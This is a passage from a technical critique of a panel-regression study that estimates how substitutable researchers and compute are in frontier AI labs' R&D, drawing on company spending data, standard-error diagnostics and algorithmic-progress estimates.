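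Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion is only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full amount $2 billion. A four-year schedule would make it $4 billion. Even if we keep OpenAI's own categories, the ratio of research to training compute spending is therefore 2:3 or 4:3, depending on the schedule.

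A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research compute from training compute. Epoch therefore combined the two into about $5 billion of R&D compute and separately estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models at about $500 million, or 10% of the total. Most of what OpenAI called training compute must have gone to something else, such as trial runs, generating synthetic data, or models it never released.

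The training compute in Whitfill and Wu's panel covers only final runs of released models. The 1:3 ratio compares research with training defined much more broadly, so applying it to final runs understates research compute. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. The ratio would give only 33 cents, which is too low by a factor of 28.

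Epoch's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs, 150 times the commenter's $30 million. The one-third rule accounts for a factor of 28. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from training compute, because the $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP in the worked example would cost only about $90 million at the commenter's prices.

One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of that second gap. OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024 but released it in early 2025, so counting models by release date puts it just outside the panel. Epoch estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges implies a cost of about $390 million. If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, even the smallest cluster and shortest run would amount to nearly $8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the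 training total in the example.

Epoch's estimate covered one company in one year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended it to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of final runs from the FLOP needed to train each released model, the rental price of chips and the fraction of top speed the chips achieve. To allow for the delay between training and release, they compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

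| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The one-third rule is too low for all three companies, by a factor of about 10 for MiniMax and 21 for Z.ai. The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. About 40% of its estimated final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out all of the company's Hailuo models lowers its share to 12.2%. Denain and Wu consider this a lower bound because they can't remove the experiments behind those models from total R&D spending.

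These are also shares of spending, while the panel measures compute in FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a dollar of experiments buys half as many FLOP as a dollar of final training, the one-third rule is still 14 times too low for OpenAI, rather than 28.

By Whitfill's argument, none of this matters if the error stayed the same over time. To check that, we need the trend within each firm, because a fixed effect would remove any constant difference between the three companies. There is some evidence of a trend at OpenAI after the panel ends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI shifted its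 efforts to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. It probably used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

The one-third rule implies that GPT-5 took less research compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included. A similar trend within the panel would mean that q was rising and that the raw-compute version understates σ. But this is only two models, and the shift happened when labs had just discovered a new way to improve models without larger final runs, so it is weak evidence about 2014 to 2023, the years that make up most of the panel. Labs in the early years may have run many small experiments for each model that made it into Epoch's database, in which case q could have started high and fallen, so we don't know the direction of the bias.

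### Staff and spending data from 2026

In more recent data, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. R&D compute cost 3.0 times as much as staff at MiniMax and 2.5 times as much at Z.ai. These ratios include final training runs. Excluding those runs, using Denain and Wu's figures for their share of R&D compute, leaves both ratios above 2, compared with 0.004 in the worked example for OpenAI.

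Denain and Wu give almost the same R&D compute spending for MiniMax over a twelve-month period that includes these nine months, so at least one of the two periods or amounts must be wrong.

For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports from late 2025, which put the company's R&D compute at $4.1 billion for the year and its inference compute at $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion of its spending covered staff and everything else, so R&D compute must have cost at least 1.4 times as much as staff.

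These ratios measure the level of research spending far better than anything in the panel. We still can't estimate σ from them, because each firm has only one observation. The staff costs also cover all employees, so they don't separate researchers from everyone else.

Longer series are starting to appear for total compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2023 figure falls within Whitfill and Wu's panel and could help check their research compute for that year, but someone would first have to separate spending on R&D from spending on serving customers. Estimates of physical capacity also cover every use of the chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers into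 the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives a partial split of its compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $1.20 billion of the 2025 amount and at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 amount. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

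Labs' internal use of their own AI systems is a problem for anyone extending the panel beyond 2024. When Anthropic's AI system, Claude, writes code for the company's researchers, it uses chips to do work that people would otherwise do. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this compute belongs with research labor, because copies of an AI researcher count as labor, but a company's accounts record it as R&D compute. If we put all of it under research compute, a lab replacing researchers with AI systems would appear to be replacing them with experiments.

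## Running the regressions and reading their precision

Whitfill and Wu ran both regressions on the same 27 observations, with a separate constant for each firm. This is equivalent to subtracting each firm's average from every variable and fitting a single slope to what is left. Each regression therefore uses only how compute per employee changed within each firm as that firm's relative price, w/r, changed, and never compares DeepMind with OpenAI.

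| | Raw-compute version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.583 | -0.103 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.341 | 0.176 |
| Monte Carlo standard error | 0.657 | 0.419 |
| R² | 0.857 | 0.982 |
| 95% interval, Monte Carlo error (calculated) | 1.3 to 3.9 | -0.9 to 0.7 |
| 95% interval, clustered error (calculated) | 1.5 to 3.7 | -0.7 to 0.5 |

R² is the share of the variation in compute per employee that the regression accounts for. The frontier-experiments version has the higher R², but mostly for a mechanical reason. The panel sets research compute at a third of training compute, so training compute is on both sides of that regression. If we subtract ln K_tra from both sides, the coefficient on ln(w/r) stays exactly the same, and only headcount remains on the left:

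$$-\ln H=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(b-1)\ln K_{tra}$$

Here b is the coefficient on training compute in the original regression. The estimate of -0.103 therefore comes entirely from headcounts. It means that if a firm had the same training compute in two different years, its staff grew by about 0.1% between them for each 1% rise in the relative price of researchers.

### Why σ cannot be negative

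A negative σ would mean that labs use more researchers when researchers become more expensive. A lab that minimises its costs would never do this. Suppose wages rise while the price of experiments stays the same. Any mix with more researchers and fewer experiments that delivers the same research effort was no cheaper at the old wage, or the lab would already have chosen it. The wage rise adds more to the cost of that mix than to the cost of the lab's current one, which uses fewer researchers.

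The CES formula also breaks down when σ is negative. A σ of -0.103 corresponds to a ρ of about 10.7. With any ρ above 1, a lab would get more for its money from one input alone than from a mixture, so it would buy only researchers or only experiments.

The regression doesn't impose any of this, so it can return any slope. If the true σ is zero or slightly positive, noise will often make the estimate negative. The estimate of -0.103 is 0.6 clustered standard errors from zero, so by itself it is no evidence against the model.

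### Two kinds of standard error

The clustered standard error deals with the fact that a firm's observations in different years aren't independent. If OpenAI had unusually high compute per employee in 2021, it probably did in 2022 too, so the second year adds less information than a new firm would. Clustering by firm allows for any pattern of correlation within a firm but assumes that the firms are independent of each other. For the raw-compute version, and leaving out a small-sample correction, the formula is

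$$SE^2=\frac{\sum_g s_g^2}{\left(\sum_{g,t} p_{gt}^2\right)^2},\qquad s_g=\sum_t p_{gt}\,u_{gt}$$

where p is ln(w/r) minus the firm's average, u is the vertical distance from the fitted line, g is the firm and t is the year. Each firm contributes one number, s, which is large if the firm's own data would prefer a different slope.

This calculation takes the data as given. The Monte Carlo standard error is meant to account for errors in the data as well, since Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the values. They decided how uncertain they were about each variable and added random noise of that size to the panel. They combined this with a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole firms at random, with replacement, to form a new sample. They repeated the procedure many times, and the Monte Carlo standard error is the spread of the resulting estimates of σ. It is about twice the clustered error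 for the raw-compute version and 2.4 times for the frontier-experiments version.

The second kind of error, the Monte Carlo error, depends on what Whitfill and Wu believed about their own data. For frontier experiments, it was 0.30 in the forum version of the study and 0.419 in the preprint, although the estimate and the clustered error stayed the same.

The noise is also independent across variables, so it poorly represents the panel's most worrying errors, such as a steady drift away from the one-third rule. Random noise mostly widens the spread of the estimates and can't reveal the bias from such a drift. Ho and Whitfill later wrote in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people think.

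### Confidence intervals

Whitfill and Wu report no confidence intervals for these estimates, but we can calculate them from the standard errors. With the Monte Carlo errors and the usual normal critical value of 1.96, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and -0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. For the clustered errors, a common choice is a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The clusters here are the four firms, so there are 3 degrees of freedom and the critical value is 3.18. The intervals are then 1.5 to 3.7 for raw compute and -0.7 to 0.5 for frontier experiments.

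The intervals for the two versions lie on opposite sides of 1, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the versions, which comes from how they count compute. Tom Davidson's best guess of 0.83 to 1 falls between the two Monte Carlo intervals, so taken at face value, both intervals exclude it.

The data don't establish that compute and research labor are perfect complements, even in the frontier-experiments version. Once we discard the impossible negative values, the Monte Carlo interval runs from 0 to about 0.7, which just includes the manufacturing figure of 0.7. With γ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort would be between today's level and nearly 6 times that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study only for the possibility that experimental compute "could be a strong complement to research labor". I think this is about as much as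 the frontier-experiments estimate can support, and the citation leaves out the raw-compute estimate.

### Four firms are too few

Clustered standard errors are unreliable here because the formula uses only four values of s to estimate how much firms vary. The theory behind it relies on averages settling down over many clusters, and four are too few. Least squares also forces the four values to add up to zero, so only three are free to vary, and if they happen to be small, the standard error will be far too small. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, advises against relying on the standard clustered error and large-sample theory alone. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) likewise treats the accuracy of clustered errors as a result for many clusters. Using the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom widens the intervals but doesn't solve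 the problem. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) notes that this distribution is correct only under "extremely strong assumptions" and can be unreliable when clusters are few or very different from each other.

The four firms are very different. A firm influences the slope in proportion to how much its relative price moved around its own average, and a long series with a steady trend has far more of this movement than a short one. If w/r rose at the same steady rate for every firm, the years listed for the panel would give these weights:

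| Firm | Years | Weight in the raw-compute slope |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 11 | 64% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.3% |

The two observations that the listed years don't account for would change these weights a little, but the raw-compute estimate is still effectively based on about two firms. With two clusters, there is 1 degree of freedom and the critical value is 12.7, so the confidence interval from the clustered standard error would run from about -1.8 to 6.9. This crude calculation gives an idea of how much the apparent precision depends on counting Anthropic and DeepSeek as full clusters.

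*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends leaving out one cluster (here, one firm) at a time to see how far the estimate moves, even when there is no reason to suspect any one cluster. Whitfill and Wu don't report this check, but their regression on DeepMind alone gives 2.297. If DeepMind has 64% of the weight, the other firms must have a combined slope of about 3.1 for the overall estimate to be 2.58. The estimate would therefore probably still imply that researchers and compute are substitutes if either of the two big firms were left out.

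Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of having so few firms. The guide recommends the wild cluster bootstrap, which in its simplest form keeps or reverses the sign of all of a firm's residuals at once. Four firms allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each 6.25% of the total, which is too few to locate where the outer 5% of the distribution begins. If the kind of bootstrap in the Monte Carlo error draws four firms with replacement, 32% of the samples omit DeepMind. About 6% omit both DeepMind and OpenAI, so the slope in those samples depends on a handful of observations from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

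The firms probably aren't independent of each other either, since they buy similar chips and compete for the same researchers. A jump in demand for AI after 2022 could have raised compute per employee at all four at once. Clustering by year as well as by firm allows for such shared shocks, but it also needs many clusters, and the panel has only 11 years.

### The robustness checks

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on three smaller samples and with different compute prices. The first sample starts in 2020, to cover only the period since GPT-3. The second drops 2024, in case AI systems had begun to contribute to research by then. The third includes only DeepMind, the firm with the best wage data. In the table, the brackets show the clustered error and then the Monte Carlo error, and the intervals are calculated from the Monte Carlo error.

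| Regression | Observations | Raw-compute σ | 95% interval | Frontier-experiments σ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.583 (0.341; 0.657) | 1.3 to 3.9 | -0.103 (0.176; 0.419) | -0.9 to 0.7 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.486 (0.672; 0.633) | 0.2 to 2.7 | -0.769 (0.464; 0.567) | -1.9 to 0.3 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.638 (0.449; 0.449) | 1.8 to 3.5 | -0.129 (0.128; 0.418) | -0.9 to 0.7 |
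| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.297 (0.556; 0.810) | 0.7 to 3.9 | -0.007 (0.281; 0.422) | -0.8 to 0.8 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.893 (0.103; 0.123) | 0.7 to 1.1 | -0.127 (0.116; 0.155) | -0.4 to 0.2 |

Some of these standard errors look odd. The first figure for DeepMind can't be clustered by firm, because the formula above always gives zero for a single firm, so it must be another kind of error that the study doesn't specify. The Monte Carlo error should normally be larger than the clustered error because it adds uncertainty about the data, but it is smaller in the raw-compute regression from 2020. Without 2024, the two are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

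Whitfill and Wu report that their results stay "qualitatively similar" in every case they tried, with researchers and compute as substitutes in the raw-compute version and complements in the frontier-experiments version. The claim holds for frontier experiments, where all five estimates are below zero and all five intervals end below 1, so none of the checks suggests substitutes. These checks reuse most of the same data, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate studies would be. An instrumental-variable version of the main regressions also gives similar results.

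The estimate of -0.769 from 2020 onward is harder than the other estimates to attribute to noise, since it is 1.7 clustered standard errors below zero, the lowest value the model allows. With so few firms, it could still be due to chance. It could also mean that something outside the model, such as rapid hiring for new products, raised headcounts while compute was getting cheaper.

For raw compute, the claim is weaker. Dropping 2024 hardly changes the estimate, and the DeepMind estimate is also well above 1, although its Monte Carlo interval includes 1. From 2020 onward the estimate falls to 1.486, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.7. The most recent years are the most relevant to what labs would do now, and on their own they are compatible with fairly strong complements as well as strong substitutes. The fall from 2.58 might mean that σ has declined, but the errors are too large to tell. With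 adjusted prices the estimate is 0.893, which is on the complements side of 1, so the claim is simply wrong for this check as published. (The interval does include 1.)

The study mentions other checks, including a sample starting in 2022 and different ways of calculating wages and research compute, but does not give their results.

### What the price adjustment was

The study describes the last check only as a change in how it calculates compute prices. Whitfill almost certainly explains the change in a comment under the forum version, where he reports the same estimate (0.89) and standard error (0.10). Another commenter had argued that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill replied that, if so, the raw-compute regression understated how fast compute was getting cheaper. He divided the price of compute by algorithmic efficiency, which he assumed doubles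 every eight months, based on a figure from Epoch AI.

This adjustment multiplies the rise in w/r between 2014 and 2024 by about 33,000, because ten years contain 15 doublings. It also makes the standard errors much smaller. Adding a steep trend to every firm's relative price spreads the data out along the horizontal axis, so any slope looks more precise even though the underlying data are no better.

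There also seems to be a mistake in the adjustment. If A multiplies research compute in the CES function, repeating the earlier derivation gives

$$\ln\frac{A\,K_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w\,A}{r}+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

A belongs on both sides of the equation, because better algorithms make each unit of effective compute cheaper and give the lab more effective compute per researcher. The equation in Whitfill's comment includes A only on the price side. Omitting it from the left side makes the estimate of σ too low, just as understating the growth of research compute would.

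The published estimates suggest that the regression has the same omission. Suppose prices and compute per employee grew at steady rates. Slopes of 2.583 without A and 0.893 with A on the price side alone would then imply these yearly growth factors:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Relative price, w/r | 1.7-fold |
| Compute per employee | 4.1-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, A | 2.8-fold |
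| Adjusted relative price, wA/r | 4.9-fold |
| Effective compute per employee | 11.7-fold |

With A on both sides, σ would be ln 11.7 / ln 4.9, or about 1.5. Under steady growth, a correct adjustment could not have brought the estimate below 1, because it adds the same amount to the growth of both logarithms. This moves a slope of 2.58 towards 1 but not past it.

The exact value depends on how fast algorithms improve. By the same calculation, σ would be about 1.8 if A doubled every 16 months and 1.3 if it doubled every four months. Real growth was less steady, so only a new regression could give a proper estimate. Whitfill and Wu have posted their main data file online, so this would be fairly easy. Until someone does it, I would not treat 0.893 as evidence that researchers and compute are complements.

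The frontier-experiments column has a related problem. A cancels out of the number of frontier experiments, so the adjustment should leave the estimate unchanged at -0.103, as Whitfill pointed out in the same comment. The published figure is -0.127, which suggests that this regression used the adjusted price too. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but the smaller standard errors in that row don't justify more confidence in it than in the main result.

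## Choosing how to count compute: total, adjusted for algorithms, or relative to the frontier

The two versions of the model lead to opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations because they use prices for different things. Between 2014 and 2024, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, but an experiment the size of a frontier training run became much more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than the price of compute fell.

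Over the same years, the share of research spending in the panel that went to wages fell, and the share that went to compute rose. Whitfill and Wu explain in the study that if compute was getting cheaper, this shift suggests labs treat compute and researchers as substitutes, since they must have bought so much more compute that their spending on it rose anyway. If experiments were getting more expensive, the same shift suggests labs treat the two as complements, because they paid the higher price instead of making do with more researchers. A commenter on the forum version gave a similar explanation, and Whitfill agreed.

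The commenter also noticed that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which made the case for complements weaker than expected. This also weakens the case for substitutes. If compute per employee rises exactly as fast as the relative price, w/r, the budget split stays the same and σ is 1, whichever way we count compute. The growing share of spending on compute pushes one estimate above 1 and the other below it.

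### What the one-third rule does to the frontier-experiments version

The one-third rule fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run. If we replace K_res with K_tra/3 in the frontier-experiments equation and rearrange, we get

$$\ln H=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{r\,K_{tra}}{w}$$

The fraction is the cost of a frontier training run, measured in researcher-years. Labs hired heavily while frontier runs became more expensive, which in this equation means σ is above zero. If σ were zero, researchers and compute would be perfect complements, and each experiment would require a fixed number of researchers. With the number of experiments also fixed, headcounts would never change.

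The regression gave a σ of -0.10 because it estimates separate coefficients for ln(w/r) and ln K_tra, and the study takes σ from the first alone. According to the model, the second should be 1-σ, or about 1.10. The study doesn't report its estimate of this second coefficient, but we can approximate it from the yearly growth rates inferred in the previous section (1.7-fold for w/r and 4.1-fold for compute per employee). If headcounts grew by 50% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the coefficient would be about 0.8. It would be 1.10 only if headcounts had shrunk.

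We can also see what σ would be if both coefficients had to obey the model. Let k, p and h be the yearly growth of compute per employee, w/r and headcount, all in logarithms. With steady growth, the two versions give

$$\sigma_{raw}=\frac{k}{p},\qquad \sigma_{frontier}=\frac{h}{h+k-p}$$

For headcount growth of 20%, 50% and 100% a year, the frontier-experiments σ is about 0.17, 0.32 and 0.44. At these values, researchers and compute are still strong complements, and with γ = 0.5, research effort can reach only 1.2 to 1.7 times today's level. But all three values are above both zero and the published estimate.

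The disagreement between the versions is partly built into the formulas. When headcounts are rising, the raw-compute σ is above 1 whenever k is larger than p, which is exactly when the frontier-experiments σ is below 1. Under the one-third rule, a panel with steady trends could not have shown researchers and compute to be substitutes in both versions.

### The argument for preferring frontier experiments

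In the forum version of the study, Whitfill and Wu favored the frontier-experiments version, with reservations. If the raw-compute version were correct, training compute would not belong in the equation, and adding it should not change the coefficient on ln(w/r). Instead the coefficient fell from 2.58 to -0.10. They acknowledged in a footnote that this reasoning could fail, because adding a variable can make the bias worse if both versions are wrong. In the preprint, they repeat the argument but no longer state a preference. They weigh it against the better data behind the raw-compute version and say it isn't obvious which version is correct.

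The one-third rule makes the argument weaker than the footnote suggests, because it puts training compute on both sides of the regression. In a year when a lab has unusually high compute per employee, its training compute will usually be high too. Training compute then gets a positive coefficient, b, even if it has no effect on how labs do research. If the raw-compute version is true apart from random variation, the coefficient on ln(w/r) changes from σ to

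$$\sigma(1-b)-b\,\frac{h}{p}$$

If the true σ is 2.58 and headcounts grow by 50% a year, a b of about 0.81 is enough to produce the published figure of -0.10. b would have that value if the random swings in compute per employee were about twice as large as those in headcount and unrelated to them. This is plausible because a lab's total training compute jumps when it releases a big model and stays flat otherwise, while its headcount grows more smoothly.

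As b approaches 1, the coefficient approaches -h/p, or about -0.74 in this example. Rapid hiring and erratic training totals can therefore together give a negative estimate even when researchers and compute are strong substitutes. This may be why the regression from 2020 onward gave -0.77. The fall in the coefficient is poor evidence against the raw-compute version, though that version could still be wrong for other reasons.

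### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

A commenter on Tom Davidson's article about compute bottlenecks estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while the human labor going into frontier AI research had grown by only three or four. If compute and labor were strong complements, such uneven growth should mean that either researchers were nearly worthless in 2012 or extra compute is nearly worthless today.

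The CES formula supports this. Suppose compute and labor matter equally today (γ = 0.5), and that in 2012 compute was 10⁸ times smaller and labor about 3,000 times smaller. Doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would then have raised research effort by 0.7% if σ is 0.7, the manufacturing figure, and by 8% if σ is 0.83. The commenter thought more researchers would obviously have brought serious gains even when labs had much less compute.

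Davidson found this a compelling objection to low values of σ for total compute, but a much weaker one when compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. He guessed that labs could run slightly fewer of these experiments than a decade earlier, while the effective supply of research labor had grown perhaps tenfold. A change of that size can make compute more of a bottleneck while additional researchers still contribute to progress.

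Another participant objected that the quantities mean little without prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to labor, so labs should have bought more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. If w/r rose 1.7-fold a year for all 13 years, as in Whitfill and Wu's panel, it rose by about three orders of magnitude. Compute per researcher rose by four or five, which implies a σ of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. This estimate is crude, but its quantities don't rely on the one-third rule. Like the raw-compute version, it suggests that total compute and researchers are substitutes. It doesn't show whether total compute is the right thing to count.

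### A lab staffed by slow researchers

The same commenter proposed a thought experiment that applies to both versions. A company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly, and its best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster and were all as good as the best human researchers should progress at least ten times faster than OpenAI, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the human level.

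Davidson answered that under strong complementarity, the aliens would have more compute than they could use, because they couldn't write code fast enough to keep the chips busy. Human researchers constantly ask for more compute, so experiments do seem to matter at the human level. But he thought extra compute would probably be useful even to the aliens, who could search automatically over many model designs or run every experiment at large scale. Evolution, after all, produced intelligence with almost no thought and an enormous amount of trial and error. Davidson considered the alien example probably the best argument against the frontier-experiments version, though a defender could accept that the aliens would have no use for more chips.

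The symmetry in the argument is more questionable than it looks. The table shows what the CES formula implies if we treat the difference in speed as a tenfold change in labor, with γ = 0.5.

| σ | Slowdown with a tenth of the labor | Speed-up with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.3-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.83 | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
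| 2 | 2.3-fold | 4.3-fold |

The slowdown equals the speed-up only at σ = 1, so anyone who infers one from the other is assuming that labor and compute aren't complements. A slowdown close to tenfold would suggest that they are strong complements.

Cost minimisation can also explain the coincidence. A lab that minimises its costs balances its spending on chips and researchers, so both matter at the margin however fast the researchers are. A company of slow aliens would buy fewer chips than OpenAI, but its staff might complain just as much about a lack of compute. The thought experiment therefore gives little reason to rule out that chips and researchers are complements, although Davidson's point about automated search makes σ = 0 hard to believe.

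### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Counting better algorithms as extra compute, as the variant that gave 0.893 should have done, puts algorithmic efficiency, A, on both sides of the raw-compute equation. If a is its yearly growth in logarithms, steady growth gives

$$\sigma_{adjusted}=\frac{k+a}{p+a},\qquad \sigma_{adjusted}-1=\frac{p}{p+a}\left(\frac{k}{p}-1\right)$$

The adjustment shrinks the distance between σ and 1 by a factor of p/(p+a).

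The size of the correction depends on a, which is uncertain. Whitfill's eight-month doubling time comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' statistical analysis of published language models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, later pointed out that this analysis gives a biased rate of progress if developers give more compute to models with better algorithms and the data don't fully record how good the algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since 2019, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

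Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to try to reconstruct the gains from better algorithms. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, though multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7 times.

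They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and found that the gap widens with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this gap to 2023 compute budgets and combining it with the gains from other innovations gives a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At a fixed small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress may have been only 20-fold in a decade.

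| Basis for the growth of A | Growth per year | Adjusted σ |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | none | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets | 1.35-fold | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, budgets of leading models | 2.1-fold | 1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 1.6 |
| Whitfill's assumption | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |

These values are rough because they come from inferred growth rates, and the relevant row depends on the size of the labs' experiments. If most experiments are small, algorithmic progress has increased effective research compute much less than the headline rates imply.

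A cancels out of the frontier-experiments version only if better algorithms help experiments and final training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since the largest gains appeared only at large scale. Whitfill also tentatively suggested that a lab could "freeze the frontier" by continuing to train models of the same capability instead of larger ones. As algorithms improved, these models and the experiments measured against them would take less and less compute. The number of experiments would then be proportional to A·K_res, as in the adjusted raw-compute version.

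### Whether small experiments are enough

The choice between the versions depends mainly on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the answer unclear.

Gundlach and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that scale matters. In their reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a log scale, and both save more compute at larger scales. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets, and a new recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that innovations like these can look modest in small tests, so researchers may fail to recognise them without a lot of compute. Some algorithms could even do worse than existing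 ones at small scale but better at large scale.

The second change, for example, replaced a recipe published in 2020, which was based on trends fitted to a series of training runs. Later work found that the trends were wrong, partly because the models in those runs were too small. A frontier lab that followed the recipe would have wasted much of its training budget. More thinking might have caught some of the mistakes, such as leaving out part of each model's parameters, but larger experiments would have made the error much easier to see.

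Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs by training models that were tiny by current standards at several sizes and comparing the slopes, which any lab can do with a new idea. They already knew which idea to test, and their largest estimates depend on extending those slopes across several orders of magnitude of compute. They also concede that better tuning of the LSTMs could change the result. Still, their method is evidence that well-designed small experiments can reveal a good deal about large models. Most of the other improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried, so small experiments would have been enough to find them.

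All this suggests that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, but more slowly than the frontier does. We might expect σ to lie between the two published estimates in that case, but the panel's trends don't support this. Suppose a useful experiment grows in proportion to training compute raised to a power α (alpha). The raw-compute version is α = 0 and the frontier-experiments version is α = 1. With steady growth, and k+h as the growth of training compute, the implied elasticity is

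$$\sigma=\frac{k-\alpha(k+h)}{p-\alpha(k+h)}$$

The table again assumes that headcounts grew by 50% a year.

| α | Size of a useful experiment when frontier runs grow tenfold | Price of an experiment relative to a researcher, yearly change | Experiments per researcher, yearly change | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.58 | × 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | × 0.83 | × 2.9 | 5.7 |
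| 0.5 | 3.2 times | × 1.4 | × 1.7 | impossible (-1.4) |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | × 2.5 | × 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10 times | × 3.6 | × 0.67 | 0.32 |

As α increases from zero, σ initially rises. Near α = 0.3, the price of an experiment relative to a researcher hardly changes, so σ can't be estimated from the trends. From there to about α = 0.78, σ is negative because labs ran more experiments per researcher even as experiments became relatively more expensive. A cost-minimising lab would do this only if something else had changed, such as experiments becoming more important to research. Different headcount growth shifts the range of α where σ is negative but doesn't eliminate it.

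If the right α is somewhere in the middle, the panel doesn't yield a sensible elasticity, and averaging 2.58 and -0.10 would be a mistake. In that case, either the figures overstate how fast compute grew, or labs' spending responded to something other than relative prices.

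## Whether labs' spending reveals the elasticity

However we count compute, the regression slope equals σ only if labs bought the cheapest mix of researchers and compute at the prices in the panel. Labs may have faced costs that the panel leaves out, or bought chips for reasons unrelated to research. In either case, the slope could differ from σ even if every headcount and chip price were correct.

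### The ninefold mismatch

Thomas Kwa of METR raised the main objection of this kind in his comments on the forum where Whitfill and Wu first published the study (*All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*). He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by about 1.5, but that doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. He also guessed that Anthropic spent about 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute.

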